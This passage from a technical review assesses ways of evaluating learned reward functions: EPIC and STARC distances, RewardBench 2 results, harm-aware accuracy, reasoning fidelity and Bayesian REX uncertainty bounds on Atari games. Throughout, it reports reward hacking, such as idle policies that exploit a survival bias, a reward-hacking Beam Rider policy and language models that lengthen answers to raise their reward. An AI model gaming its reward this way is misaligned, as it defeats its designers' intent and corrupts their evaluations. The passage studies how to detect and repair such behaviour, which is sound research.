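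| πT | πL | Not needed | The learned reward underrates its own, better policy |

This third step is missing for whole games of Beam Rider. The learned-reward policy averaged 5,283 points, well above checkpoint D's average. But the DQfD agent that Ibarz and colleagues list as trained on the game score averaged 5,170. The scores are not directly comparable, because that agent also learned from expert play and trained under different conditions. Still, they suggest that a stronger algorithm or more training on the game score could close most of the gap between checkpoint D and the learned-reward policy.

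## Does a more accurate reward produce a better policy?

We can test a learned reward in three ways. We can check whether it ranks sampled outcomes correctly, such as pairs of clips or responses. We can check whether it ranks policies correctly by their average return. Or we can train a policy on it and check whether that policy is good. A reward that passes one test may fail the others.

Suppose we know the true ranking of 100 policies. One learned reward ranks the worst policy first but orders the other 99 correctly. It gets 4,851 of the 4,950 pairs right, or 98%, yet maximising it selects the worst policy. Another learned reward ranks the best policy first but reverses the order of the other 99. It gets only 2% of the pairs right, but maximising it selects the best policy.

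Because a policy's return is an average, a reward can order every trajectory correctly and still misorder policies, as the earlier example with squared values showed. Ordering policies correctly doesn't guarantee successful training either. In HalfCheetah, Tien and colleagues' learned reward ranked the two policies correctly, but training on it still produced a poor policy. Shang and colleagues cite a related result for language models. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a language model currently produces, training is slow however accurate the reward model is, while some errors in a reward model speed training up.

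### Judging a reward by the policy it produces

Judging a learned reward by the policy it produces can give a false negative, because a bad policy may only mean that reinforcement learning failed. Gleave and colleagues point out that it can also give a false positive, when the reward is wrong but happens to produce the right behaviour in the test environment.

The paper's example of a false positive has three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there, and the reward looks correct. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

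Making the agent's moves unreliable can reveal a difference between two rewards without removing any state. Gleave and colleagues also compare two rewards on a small grid, where only one of the rewards has a steep penalty along one edge. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both rewards have the same best route, so watching it would not distinguish them. If it sometimes slips, the best policy under the reward with the steep penalty accepts a small penalty to take a safer route.

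In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found this kind of hidden error in a trained network. Their agent moves around a small grid and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which appears in one of two corners. They fitted a reward network directly to the true reward on an expert's moves, which is easier than learning from human choices. The network's output closely matched the true reward in this environment.

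To see how the network worked, the researchers measured which pixels its output depended on, then gave it handmade images. When they removed the goal, the output was close to 1, as if the agent had reached it. When they showed the agent on one goal with a second goal still visible, the output was close to 0. The network had apparently learned to output 1 when no goal is visible and 0 otherwise. This works when there is only one goal, because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it.

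Michaud and colleagues then trained policies in a new environment with goals in both corners. The learned reward's values were now far from the true reward's, but policies trained on the two rewards earned almost identical true returns. Reaching a goal still left fewer goals visible, so it still scored higher than not reaching one. The researchers describe adding an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn a true return of zero. They did not test this, but it follows directly from the rule the network had learned.

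In two Atari games, the learned reward's output also poorly predicted how well a policy trained on it would score. In Seaquest, the learned reward relied mostly on the displayed score. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the reward became much noisier, but a policy trained on it still scored 540, or 58% of the score of a policy trained on the true reward. In Breakout, the learned reward still gave the right output at the right times without the display, but the policy trained on it scored 90, only 35% of the true-reward policy's score.

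### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues propose a measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), that compares the learned reward directly with the true one, without training a policy. Two rewards can have very different values and still rank all policies identically, for example when one is ten times the other or when they differ by potential-based shaping, so EPIC removes these differences before comparing the rewards.

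The calculation starts by putting each reward in a standard form. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the standard form is

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[ γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′) ]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random, and E is the average over these draws. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state and subtracts the average reward for leaving the old one. If shaping raises a state's potential, it also changes these averages by exactly the amount needed to cancel its effect on the reward for the move. The last term removes any constant added to every reward.

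For example, an environment might have two rooms, a single action and γ = 0.5. The original reward is 1 for moving from room 1 to room 2. The shaped version adds a potential of 1 for room 2.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 to room 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Room 1 to room 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| Room 2 to room 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.125 |
| Room 2 to room 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.125 |

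The next step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of moves, called the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward has no effect. The distance is then

D(r, r̂) = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 when their standard forms agree perfectly, about 0.71 when they are unrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites. In the example, the raw rewards have a correlation of about 0.93, which would give a distance of 0.19. But their standard forms are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0.

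Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret. If π* is the best policy under the true reward r and π̂ is the best under the learned reward r̂, then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [ 16 K ‖r‖₂ / (1 − γ) ] × D(r, r̂)

‖r‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the two policies. At every time step, the probability that either policy makes a given move must be at most K times that move's probability in the coverage distribution. If either policy makes a move that has zero probability in the coverage distribution, no value of K is large enough and there is no guarantee.

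The bound is loose. Under the same conditions, the regret can't exceed 2K‖r‖₂/(1 − γ) for any learned reward, so the bound adds information only when the distance is below 1/8, which requires a correlation above about 0.97. K can also be very large. A uniform distribution over every combination of state, action and next state satisfies the condition, but it guarantees only that K is no more than the number of combinations, which is 40,000 for a grid with 100 squares and four actions.

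### Does a small distance predict a good return?

Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, a simulation in which a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards: one fitted to the true reward's values, one fitted to comparisons, and two from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations while training a policy to imitate them. They then trained new policies on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and averaged the true returns of nine runs. They also built Mirage, a reward designed to mislead, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

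| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
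| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC distance separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, and the same split holds in the changed maze. It is less useful for comparing the two good ones. The reward fitted to comparisons is further from the true reward than the one fitted to reward values, but training on it gave a higher return in the changed maze than training on either of the other two. The experiment shows that EPIC can detect large failures, but with only four learned rewards, it doesn't show that EPIC can choose between rewards of similar quality.

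Judging the two AIRL rewards only by the policies trained alongside them would also give a false positive. Those policies had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as good as the policy trained on the true reward. But new policies trained from scratch on the same rewards did about five times worse.

Mirage's measured distance from the true reward depends heavily on which moves are used to compare them. Random moves rarely reach the misleading spot, so with those alone Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards. An expert's moves alone are even worse at revealing the difference, giving a distance of 0.00005. Only a mixture of the two exposed the problem, because the expert's moves often took the agent around the wall and the random ones then took it off the direct route. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible moves, but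 a researcher who doesn't know where the error lies can't be sure that the coverage includes it.

### Guarantees for every pair of policies

The EPIC bound compares only the best policy under each reward, and training rarely finds either. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticise the bound in *STARC* for this and for how it measures regret. They instead measure regret as a share of the gap between the highest and lowest possible true returns. They prove that, by this measure, a small EPIC distance does not guarantee low regret, and a large one does not guarantee that high regret is possible.

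They also explain why comparing rewards numerically fails. A reward that adds 0.001 for every hit and one that subtracts 0.001 for every hit differ by only 0.002 per hit, but they rank every pair of policies in opposite order.

Their alternative is a family of measures called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). Like EPIC, STARC puts both rewards in a standard form, rescales them to the same size and measures how far apart they are. STARC's standard form also removes a difference that doesn't affect any policy's return and that EPIC can leave in. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal chance, a reward of 1 in both states has the same average as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, so STARC treats the two rewards as the same. Two rewards have a STARC distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies identically.

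The guarantee applies directly to ranking reversals. Whenever the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (highest true return − lowest true return) × d(r, r̂)

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant that depends on the environment and the chosen measure. A small distance therefore limits how much true return any reversal can cost, including a reversal between two half-trained policies. There is also a bound in the other direction. Some pair of policies that the learned reward misranks, or at best ties, has a regret of at least another constant times the same range and distance. A large distance thus proves that the learned reward can lead to a costly choice, though not that training will make it. Any other measure with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

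These stronger guarantees hold for one environment at a time. The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues depend on how actions change the state, whereas Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to avoid this dependence. A STARC distance measured in the original PointMaze would not necessarily apply after the wall moved.

Both approaches are also hard to use when data are limited. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses this problem. On a 10-by-10 grid, an agent that can step only to neighbouring squares can make fewer than 400 different moves, out of at least 10,000 conceivable jumps between squares. EPIC's standard form averages over moves between randomly drawn states, but most of these moves never occur and have no recorded reward. Without those rewards, the averages are wrong and shaping no longer cancels. The leading STARC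 measures avoid this but need an estimate of the return from every state under some policy. Calculating that estimate can take about as much work as the policy training that direct comparison is meant to avoid.

Nyanhongo and colleagues add averages to the standard form so that it tolerates uneven samples. In domains including the video game StarCraft II and hospital records, their measure was better at recognising that two inferred rewards came from the same agent. This is useful for classifying agents, but these experiments did not test whether a small distance predicts a good policy. They describe STARC's correlation with worst-case regret as only marginally tighter than EPIC's, while Skalse and colleagues report that it can be much tighter.

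All of these measures need a true reward to compare with. When there isn't one, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other and trusting a result more when several different methods reach it. However, methods that use the same data may share its mistakes.

### What benchmark scores predict for language models

Developers of language models usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a public benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark and tested whether its scores predict anything about the models that developers train. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and three other areas.

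The scores predicted performance in best-of-N selection well. The researchers had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt in a set of standard tests, and each of 113 reward models chose one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

Training gave a different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 scores below come from a different set of tests, so they can be compared only with each other.

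| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy's score after PPO | Best-of-16 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu models and trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Three controls built from Tulu and trained on deliberately flipped preferences | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Two built from Tulu but trained on different prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
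| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |

Reward models with very low benchmark scores did produce poor policies, but the only examples are the three controls, which were trained on data with the better and worse responses swapped. Above about 50, a higher score made no visible difference. Among the nine reward models in the first row, the correlation between benchmark score and final performance is about −0.26 (calculated from the paper's figures), which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5.

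The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, was the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 responses. As a training reward, it produced a policy that scored 54.5, barely better than no training. The reward model came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the policy it trained was a Tulu model. Both descend from the same pretrained model, so a difference in later training was enough to make the reward model a poor fit for the policy. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to outputs of the model they were built from, but they did not establish that this causes the drop. They advise copying the method behind a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own model, instead of downloading the reward model.

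The similar results in the first row may partly reflect how the researchers measured performance. They reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, so if a policy improved and then declined as it over-optimised its reward, the reported result would not show the decline.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily lead to better results after training. The reward model's resistance to exploitation, such as a policy raising its reward by writing longer answers, mattered more. The report used reward models of different sizes to train a 7-billion-parameter language model, then tested it on ArenaHard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts. The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best results. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward mainly through longer answers.

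### Counting only the errors that matter

One reason accuracy predicts training poorly is that it counts every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues tried to correct this with harm-aware accuracy, which uses their theory of how errors affect training. Ordinary accuracy counts a comparison as correct if

r̂(worse response) < r̂(better response)

Harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct if

r̂(worse response) < max{ r̂(better response), V̄ }

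where V̄ is the average learned reward of the language model's own responses to that prompt, estimated from ten samples. Suppose a reward model gives the better response a 1 and the worse one a 2. If the language model's responses average 3, training will push it away from both, so the mistake is probably harmless and the new measure ignores it. If they average 1.5, training favours the worse response, and the mistake counts.

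The researchers trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and used a separate reward model as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better than ordinary accuracy with the gain in true reward, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less true reward than choosing by ordinary accuracy. But none of the correlations reached 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to responses that the language model was likely to produce did not consistently help. Accuracy was even less useful when measured on RewardBench 2 prompts instead of the training prompts, and its correlations with the gain were negative.

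Two of the 13 reward models illustrate the difficulty. Ordinary accuracy depends only on the reward model and the test data, so each has the same accuracy in every row of this table:

| Language model | Gain in true reward with InternLM2 1.8B (accuracy 82.8%) | Gain in true reward with RM-Gemma-2B (accuracy 77.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.95 | 0.40 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.28 | 0.28 |
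| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.97 | 2.01 |

Of the 13 reward models, InternLM2 gave OLMo the largest gain, just ahead of RM-Gemma-2B. But training on InternLM2 made the smaller Llama model much worse. When a GPT model compared answers from before and after training, it chose the trained model's answers less than 1% of the time. No single accuracy figure can predict both results, because the outcome depends on the policy as well as the reward.

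Harm-aware accuracy does vary with the policy, and for the smaller Llama model it correctly ranks RM-Gemma-2B first, by 86.4% to 85.0%. For Qwen it still ranks InternLM2 first, by 83.2% to 77.8%. Qwen's initial responses had such low learned rewards that almost no mistakes fell below their average, so the correction removed almost none. Shang and colleagues conclude that a reliable test may need more information than the order of responses provides.

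### Checking the reasons behind a choice

Some newer reward models write an explanation before choosing a response, so researchers can check the explanation as well as the choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers then used each one to train the same language model. The learned reward rose steadily both times, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

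The reward models' explanations differed much more than their choices. In one illustration, a user describes a presentation that went badly, and a reward model correctly chooses the sympathetic reply, but only because it contains a bulleted list. A policy trained on that judgement could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write reference explanations and check whether each reward model's reasons matched them. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, RRM-32B, the reward model whose policy collapsed, gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

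They then calculated a fidelity score, the share of comparisons in which both the choice and the reason are right. Across the reward models they used for training, this score predicted the policy's performance far better than accuracy did. But there were only seven reward models, and RRM-32B has a large influence on the result. The last two columns leave it out, using the paper's figures for the other six:

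| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity is still the better predictor, but accuracy does much better than it appears to in the full figures. Most of fidelity's advantage comes from one reward model that accuracy failed to flag, although developers would want a test to catch a model like that. The other six are all versions of Qwen3, and Lai and colleagues had trained two of them specifically to give better reasons. It is still unknown whether fidelity predicts performance for reward models from other developers.

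## How well have uncertainty estimates exposed misranked policies?

Measuring a learned reward's accuracy requires labels or the true reward, but an uncertainty estimate needs neither. It is made by comparing plausible rewards, and a policy is doubtful if its return varies widely among them. Brown and colleagues proposed the 5% lower bound to detect such policies. It failed in the opening of Beam Rider, but they also calculated it for other policies in five Atari games, where the game score shows whether each warning was right.

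### Why these rewards favour long games

In several of these games, better players survive longer, so ranking players by score roughly ranks them by game length too. In Beam Rider, the four checkpoints A to D score 481, 703, 1,829 and 2,587 points on average, and their games last an average of 1,373, 1,413, 2,390 and 2,965 steps. A constant positive reward at every step would rank all four correctly, even though it ignores shooting.

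Two design choices in Bayesian REX may strengthen this survival bias. One of its network's training tasks is to estimate how many steps separate two states, which encourages features that track time. When Brown and colleagues plotted the features for Breakout, many seemed to reverse as the game went on, so they acted as a clock. The prior also excludes any reward that gives the worst recording a negative return, which rules out rewards that are negative at almost every step.

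To test for the bias, the researchers used a policy called No-Op, which does nothing at every step. It scores 0 in all five games, but in some of them it survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps.

### The idle policy in five games

The table compares No-Op with checkpoint D, the best of the four checkpoints.

| Game | No-Op: steps | No-Op: mean | No-Op: lower bound | D: steps | D: mean | D: lower bound |
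|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Seaquest | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Breakout | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Enduro | 3,322 | 245.9 | −31.7 | 3,888 | 526.2 | 192.9 |
| Space Invaders | 504 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 848 | 150.5 | 63.8 |

Beam Rider is the clearest success. The posterior mean ranks No-Op first, but the lower bound ranks it last, far below even checkpoint A's 7.9. No-Op averages 0.001 of learned reward per step, compared with 0.019 for D, and has the higher mean only because it lasts 34 times as long. Its length also explains the extreme lower bound. The sampled rewards give an idle step slightly different values, some positive and some negative, and these differences add up over 99,994 steps. A sampled reward that gives an idle step −0.0156 gives the whole run about −1,557.

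In the submarine game Seaquest, the lower bound does not expose No-Op as misranked at all. Nearly all the sampled rewards give idling a positive value, so No-Op's long run multiplies that value rather than any disagreement among the samples. No-Op lasts 44 times as long as checkpoint D and has 44 times its posterior mean, so the learned reward gives an idle step the same value, on average, as a step of D's play.

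The lower bound works only partly in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks. No-Op never releases the ball, so it scores nothing. Its lower bound is below those of checkpoints B, C and D, but above checkpoint A's 0.5, even though A scores 1.9 points. The result also depends on when the run ended. The screen hardly changes until the player releases the ball, so No-Op's return under each sampled reward should grow in proportion to the number of steps. Over 99,994 steps instead of 7,000, its lower bound would be about 14, more than twice D's. In Brown and Niekum's earlier version of the method, No-Op did run for 99,994 steps in Breakout, and the lower bound exposed it. Its mean was 6,256.2, but its bound was −134.9, the lowest of the seven policies they tested.

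In Enduro and Space Invaders, doing nothing does not prolong the game. In Enduro, the idle car loses the race, and its game lasts about as many steps as those of checkpoints A and B. In Space Invaders, the aliens soon hit the idle ship. The posterior mean ranks No-Op last in both games, so there was no misranking of No-Op for the lower bound to correct.

### Human play cut to the same length

The human recordings of Space Invaders show the same survival bias. The table gives the figures for seven whole recordings and for their first 600 steps.

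| Behaviour | Game score | Steps | Mean, whole recording | Lower bound, whole recording | Mean, 600 steps | Lower bound, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 515 | 1,225 | 198.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 22.8 |
| Shoots only two columns of aliens | 315 | 728 | 56.2 | 25.9 | 34.6 | 15.0 |
| Fires without dodging | 210 | 638 | 44.3 | 18.6 | 40.9 | 17.1 |
| Shoots its own shelters | 80 | 712 | 47.0 | 20.6 | 33.0 | 13.3 |
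| Hides | 0 | 938 | 83.0 | 39.0 | 32.4 | 13.8 |
| Flees | 0 | 722 | 45.1 | 19.8 | 31.3 | 11.9 |
| Misses on purpose | 0 | 867 | 66.0 | 29.9 | 30.0 | 11.3 |

On the whole recordings, hiding comes second by both measures, so the lower bound gives no warning. Cutting the recordings to 600 steps puts the three highest scorers on top, but firing without dodging still ranks above shooting two columns. That order may be correct, but we can't tell because the paper lists the same game scores for the cut recordings as for the whole ones, not the points each player had after 600 steps.

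The differences after the cut are small. The player who misses on purpose still gets 63% of the good player's learned return.

The survival bias also changes over the course of play. The hiding player earned 32.4 in the first 600 steps and 50.6 in the remaining 338, nearly three times as much per step. Subtracting a constant from each step's reward would therefore not remove the bias, but comparing the same stretch of play removes much of it.

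Four human recordings of Enduro, all 3,325 steps long, support this. Both measures ranked good play first, then alternately passing cars and being passed, then staying level with the last car, and ramming other cars last. But equal length does not guarantee a correct ranking, as the opening of Beam Rider showed.

### Policies trained on the learned reward

A researcher chose the No-Op policy in advance. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores highly, so the policies it finds are a more realistic test.

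In Breakout, the lower bound gave a false alarm about one of these policies. The policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 points, almost ten times as many as checkpoint D. Its posterior mean of 98.2 was the highest in the comparison, but its lower bound was −370.2, the lowest. Someone using the lower bound to choose a policy would have preferred No-Op, which never releases the ball.

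Brown and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty was high because the policy's play was unlike the play in the recordings. The best-ranked recording scored only 32 points, and none showed a player hitting the top layers of bricks, so the data could not rule out a reward for hitting only the lower layers. The high uncertainty was therefore reasonable, even though the policy was excellent.

The earlier version of the method gave a similar false alarm in Enduro. The policy trained on the most probable reward scored 569.7, more than any other policy tested, but had the lowest bound, −176.5. Checkpoint A scored 7.7 and had a bound of −163.0.

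In Seaquest, the earlier version's lower bound ranked a worse policy above a better one. The policy trained on the most probable reward scored 570.7 points and checkpoint D scored 886.7, but their lower bounds were 24.1 and 19.3. Survival cannot explain this reversal, because the two policies lasted almost equally long (2,249 and 2,266 steps).

The two papers together give lower bounds for 17 policies trained on Bayesian REX rewards, including the reward-hacking policy from Beam Rider. The table compares each one with checkpoint D from the same game or, for the opening of Beam Rider, with the true-reward policy.

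| Learned-reward policy's true score | Lower bound below the comparison policy's | Lower bound above the comparison policy's |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the comparison policy (6 policies) | 2 | 4 |
| Better than the comparison policy (11 policies) | 3 | 8 |

The posterior mean orders 13 of the 17 pairs correctly, while the lower bound orders 10. All four of the mean's errors favour a worse learned-reward policy. The lower bound corrects none of them and adds three false alarms. The two worse policies it flags, one in Enduro and the reward-hacking policy in Beam Rider, already had lower means than their comparison policies.

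These figures are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. The comparisons come from two versions of one method, which use the same games and recordings, and checkpoint D is only partly trained. But they provide no evidence that the lower bound ranks trained policies better than the mean does, despite its success with No-Op in Beam Rider.

### Adding the suspect runs to the rankings

Brown and colleagues also tried correcting the posterior by adding to the ranked recordings and sampling the reward weights again. In Seaquest, they added a 3,000-step clip of No-Op. In Breakout, they added one run of the policy trained on the most probable reward, ranked above the original 12 recordings, and one run of No-Op, ranked below them.

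| Game and policy | True score | Mean before | Lower bound before | Mean after | Lower bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, checkpoint A | 338.6 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Seaquest, checkpoint B | 827.2 | 53.6 | 24.1 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Seaquest, checkpoint D | 887.6 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Seaquest, No-Op | 0.0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | −321.7 | −578.2 |
| Breakout, checkpoint A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
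| Breakout, checkpoint D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Breakout, learned-reward policy | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Breakout, No-Op | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Adding just one or two recordings put No-Op last in both games and removed the false alarm in Breakout, but checkpoint B now wrongly ranks above checkpoint D in Seaquest.

This is an easy test, since the researchers evaluated the corrected posterior on the same policies they had just added to its data. They did not report training a new policy on the corrected reward, and such a policy might have found another exploit. Someone also had to suspect No-Op first, and in Seaquest its lower bound gave no reason for suspicion.

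In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) apply this kind of repair repeatedly. They train a policy on a flawed reward written by a person, then learn a correction from preferences between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy. They then train on the corrected reward and repeat these steps. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that scored too highly, and leaves the reward unchanged where it already agrees with the preferences.

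They tested the procedure in four simulations: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, controlling vehicles on a motorway, and watering tomatoes in a small grid. The true reward supplied the preference labels. Some competing methods instead used an ensemble and collected preferences on the pairs of runs where its uncertainty was highest.

Comparing the trained policy with the reference policy worked at least as well as every competing method in all four simulations, and in all but the traffic simulation it was significantly better than each competitor at some stage. Part of this advantage came from how it chose pairs. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave the same correction rule to a method that chose pairs by uncertainty, that method still used preferences less efficiently in every simulation except traffic. Looking at what the trained policy did was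 therefore usually a better way to find errors than looking where the ensemble was unsure.

New policies trained on the repaired rewards also performed reliably. But in the insulin simulation, training longer on the repaired reward made the policy worse, so the repair had not removed every exploitable error.

### Ensembles and dropout on the same games

Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with two common alternatives. The first was an ensemble of five reward networks with different starting weights and training clips. The second was dropout, which randomly switches off about half the weights in the last layer of a single network. They used 50 of these random patterns to get 50 separate rewards.

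The researchers ran each policy 100 times and scored every run under every reward. The ensemble's five networks produce 500 returns, and the lower bound is roughly the 25th lowest. Each network supplies 100 of these returns, so the network that gives the lowest scores can determine the bound alone. Unlike the bound in Bayesian REX, this one also reflects chance variation between runs, because the researchers did not average over the runs first.

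The table gives the lower bounds for No-Op and checkpoint D. The three methods use different scales, so only the two figures within a cell can be compared with each other.

| Game | Bayesian REX: No-Op / D | Ensemble: No-Op / D | Dropout: No-Op / D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | −1,557.1 / 31.5 | −5,643.7 / −304.0 | −3,385.7 / 11.0 |
| Seaquest | 842.5 / 25.3 | −28,209.7 / −837.3 | 10,478.5 / 214.2 |
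| Breakout | 1.0 / 6.2 | −95,987.2 / −2,140.0 | 3,912.4 / 28.5 |
| Enduro | −31.7 / 192.9 | −3,875.9 / 270.3 | 849.8 / 422.3 |
| Space Invaders | 3.8 / 63.8 | −311.9 / 9.0 | −8.6 / 15.6 |

The ensemble ranks No-Op below D in all five games, Bayesian REX in four and dropout in two. However, the ensemble is bad at ranking the checkpoints. In Breakout, its lower bounds put A to D in the reverse of their true order. In Seaquest, it ranks A highest by both the mean and the lower bound, although A scores the fewest points of the four and has by far the shortest games. The ensemble's rewards seem to penalise long games in Seaquest, which would put No-Op last regardless of how well it played.

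Dropout has the opposite problem. Its lower bounds rank the four checkpoints correctly in every game, but they are far higher for No-Op than for D in Seaquest and Breakout, and about twice as high in Enduro. An uncertainty estimate can therefore work well on ordinary play and still fail on an exploit. Brown and colleagues also cite the theoretical objection that dropout's spread does not shrink to zero as the data grow, so it may not measure the uncertainty that comes from having too little data.

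The ensemble and dropout gave false alarms too. In Beam Rider, the two policies trained on Bayesian REX rewards scored more than 5,000 points, but both methods put these policies' lower bounds below checkpoint A's. In Seaquest, dropout made the opposite mistake by giving the two Bayesian REX policies higher bounds than checkpoint D, although they scored 722 and 607 points and D scored 884.

The comparison leaves out the most relevant policies, which Brown and colleagues trained in Seaquest on the ensemble's reward and on dropout's reward. Both policies scored 0, and a good uncertainty estimate should have exposed this, but the paper gives no lower bound for either.

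### Later tests on language models

Most later studies test uncertainty estimates on a fixed set of responses instead of on an optimised policy. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compared four methods: two kinds of ensemble, dropout, and a Bayesian linear reward on frozen features, much like Bayesian REX. Each method gives a range of plausible rewards for every response. When two responses are compared, the prediction counts as confident if their ranges do not overlap. A good method is often confident when it is right and rarely confident when it is wrong.

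The Bayesian linear reward was the best method in most settings but did worse than one of the ensembles on one training dataset. The language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers deliberately did not test the methods during reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether any of them would detect a policy that exploits the reward.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found a similar pattern on three preference datasets. Reward predictions were generally more accurate for the responses rated most certain by dropout, ensembles and other existing methods than for randomly chosen responses, though the benefit varied between datasets and measures. The paper's own method gave the best results.

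How well disagreement predicts quality also depends on where the responses come from. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained two reward models with different random seeds on labels from a third model, which served as the true reward. On ordinary responses from a language model, the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the true reward was only −0.05. On responses from a language model trained to produce high disagreement, it was −0.70. Strong disagreement was therefore a useful warning of poor quality, but differences among low levels of disagreement barely predicted quality. The experiment did not test ordinary optimisation, which seeks high rewards and may find bad responses that both models overrate.

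Best-of-N selection does apply this kind of pressure. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, had a small language model write 32 answers to each school mathematics problem and scored them with five reward models. On the 120 test problems, choosing the answer with the highest average score gave 12 correct answers. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty gave 13, as did using the lowest of the five scores. The best single reward model gave 9. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 44 of the problems, so every method chose a wrong answer for most of the problems where a correct one was available.

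Averaging the judges also reduced how far the chosen answer's score exceeded its quality. But the penalty's gain of one problem could easily be chance, so there is no clear evidence that knowing where the judges disagreed helped more than averaging alone. Afrin and Shihab also derived a statistical guarantee on how much the chosen answer's score could overstate its quality. The guarantee they calculated from the 80 problems set aside for this was no tighter than the limits of the scoring scale. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

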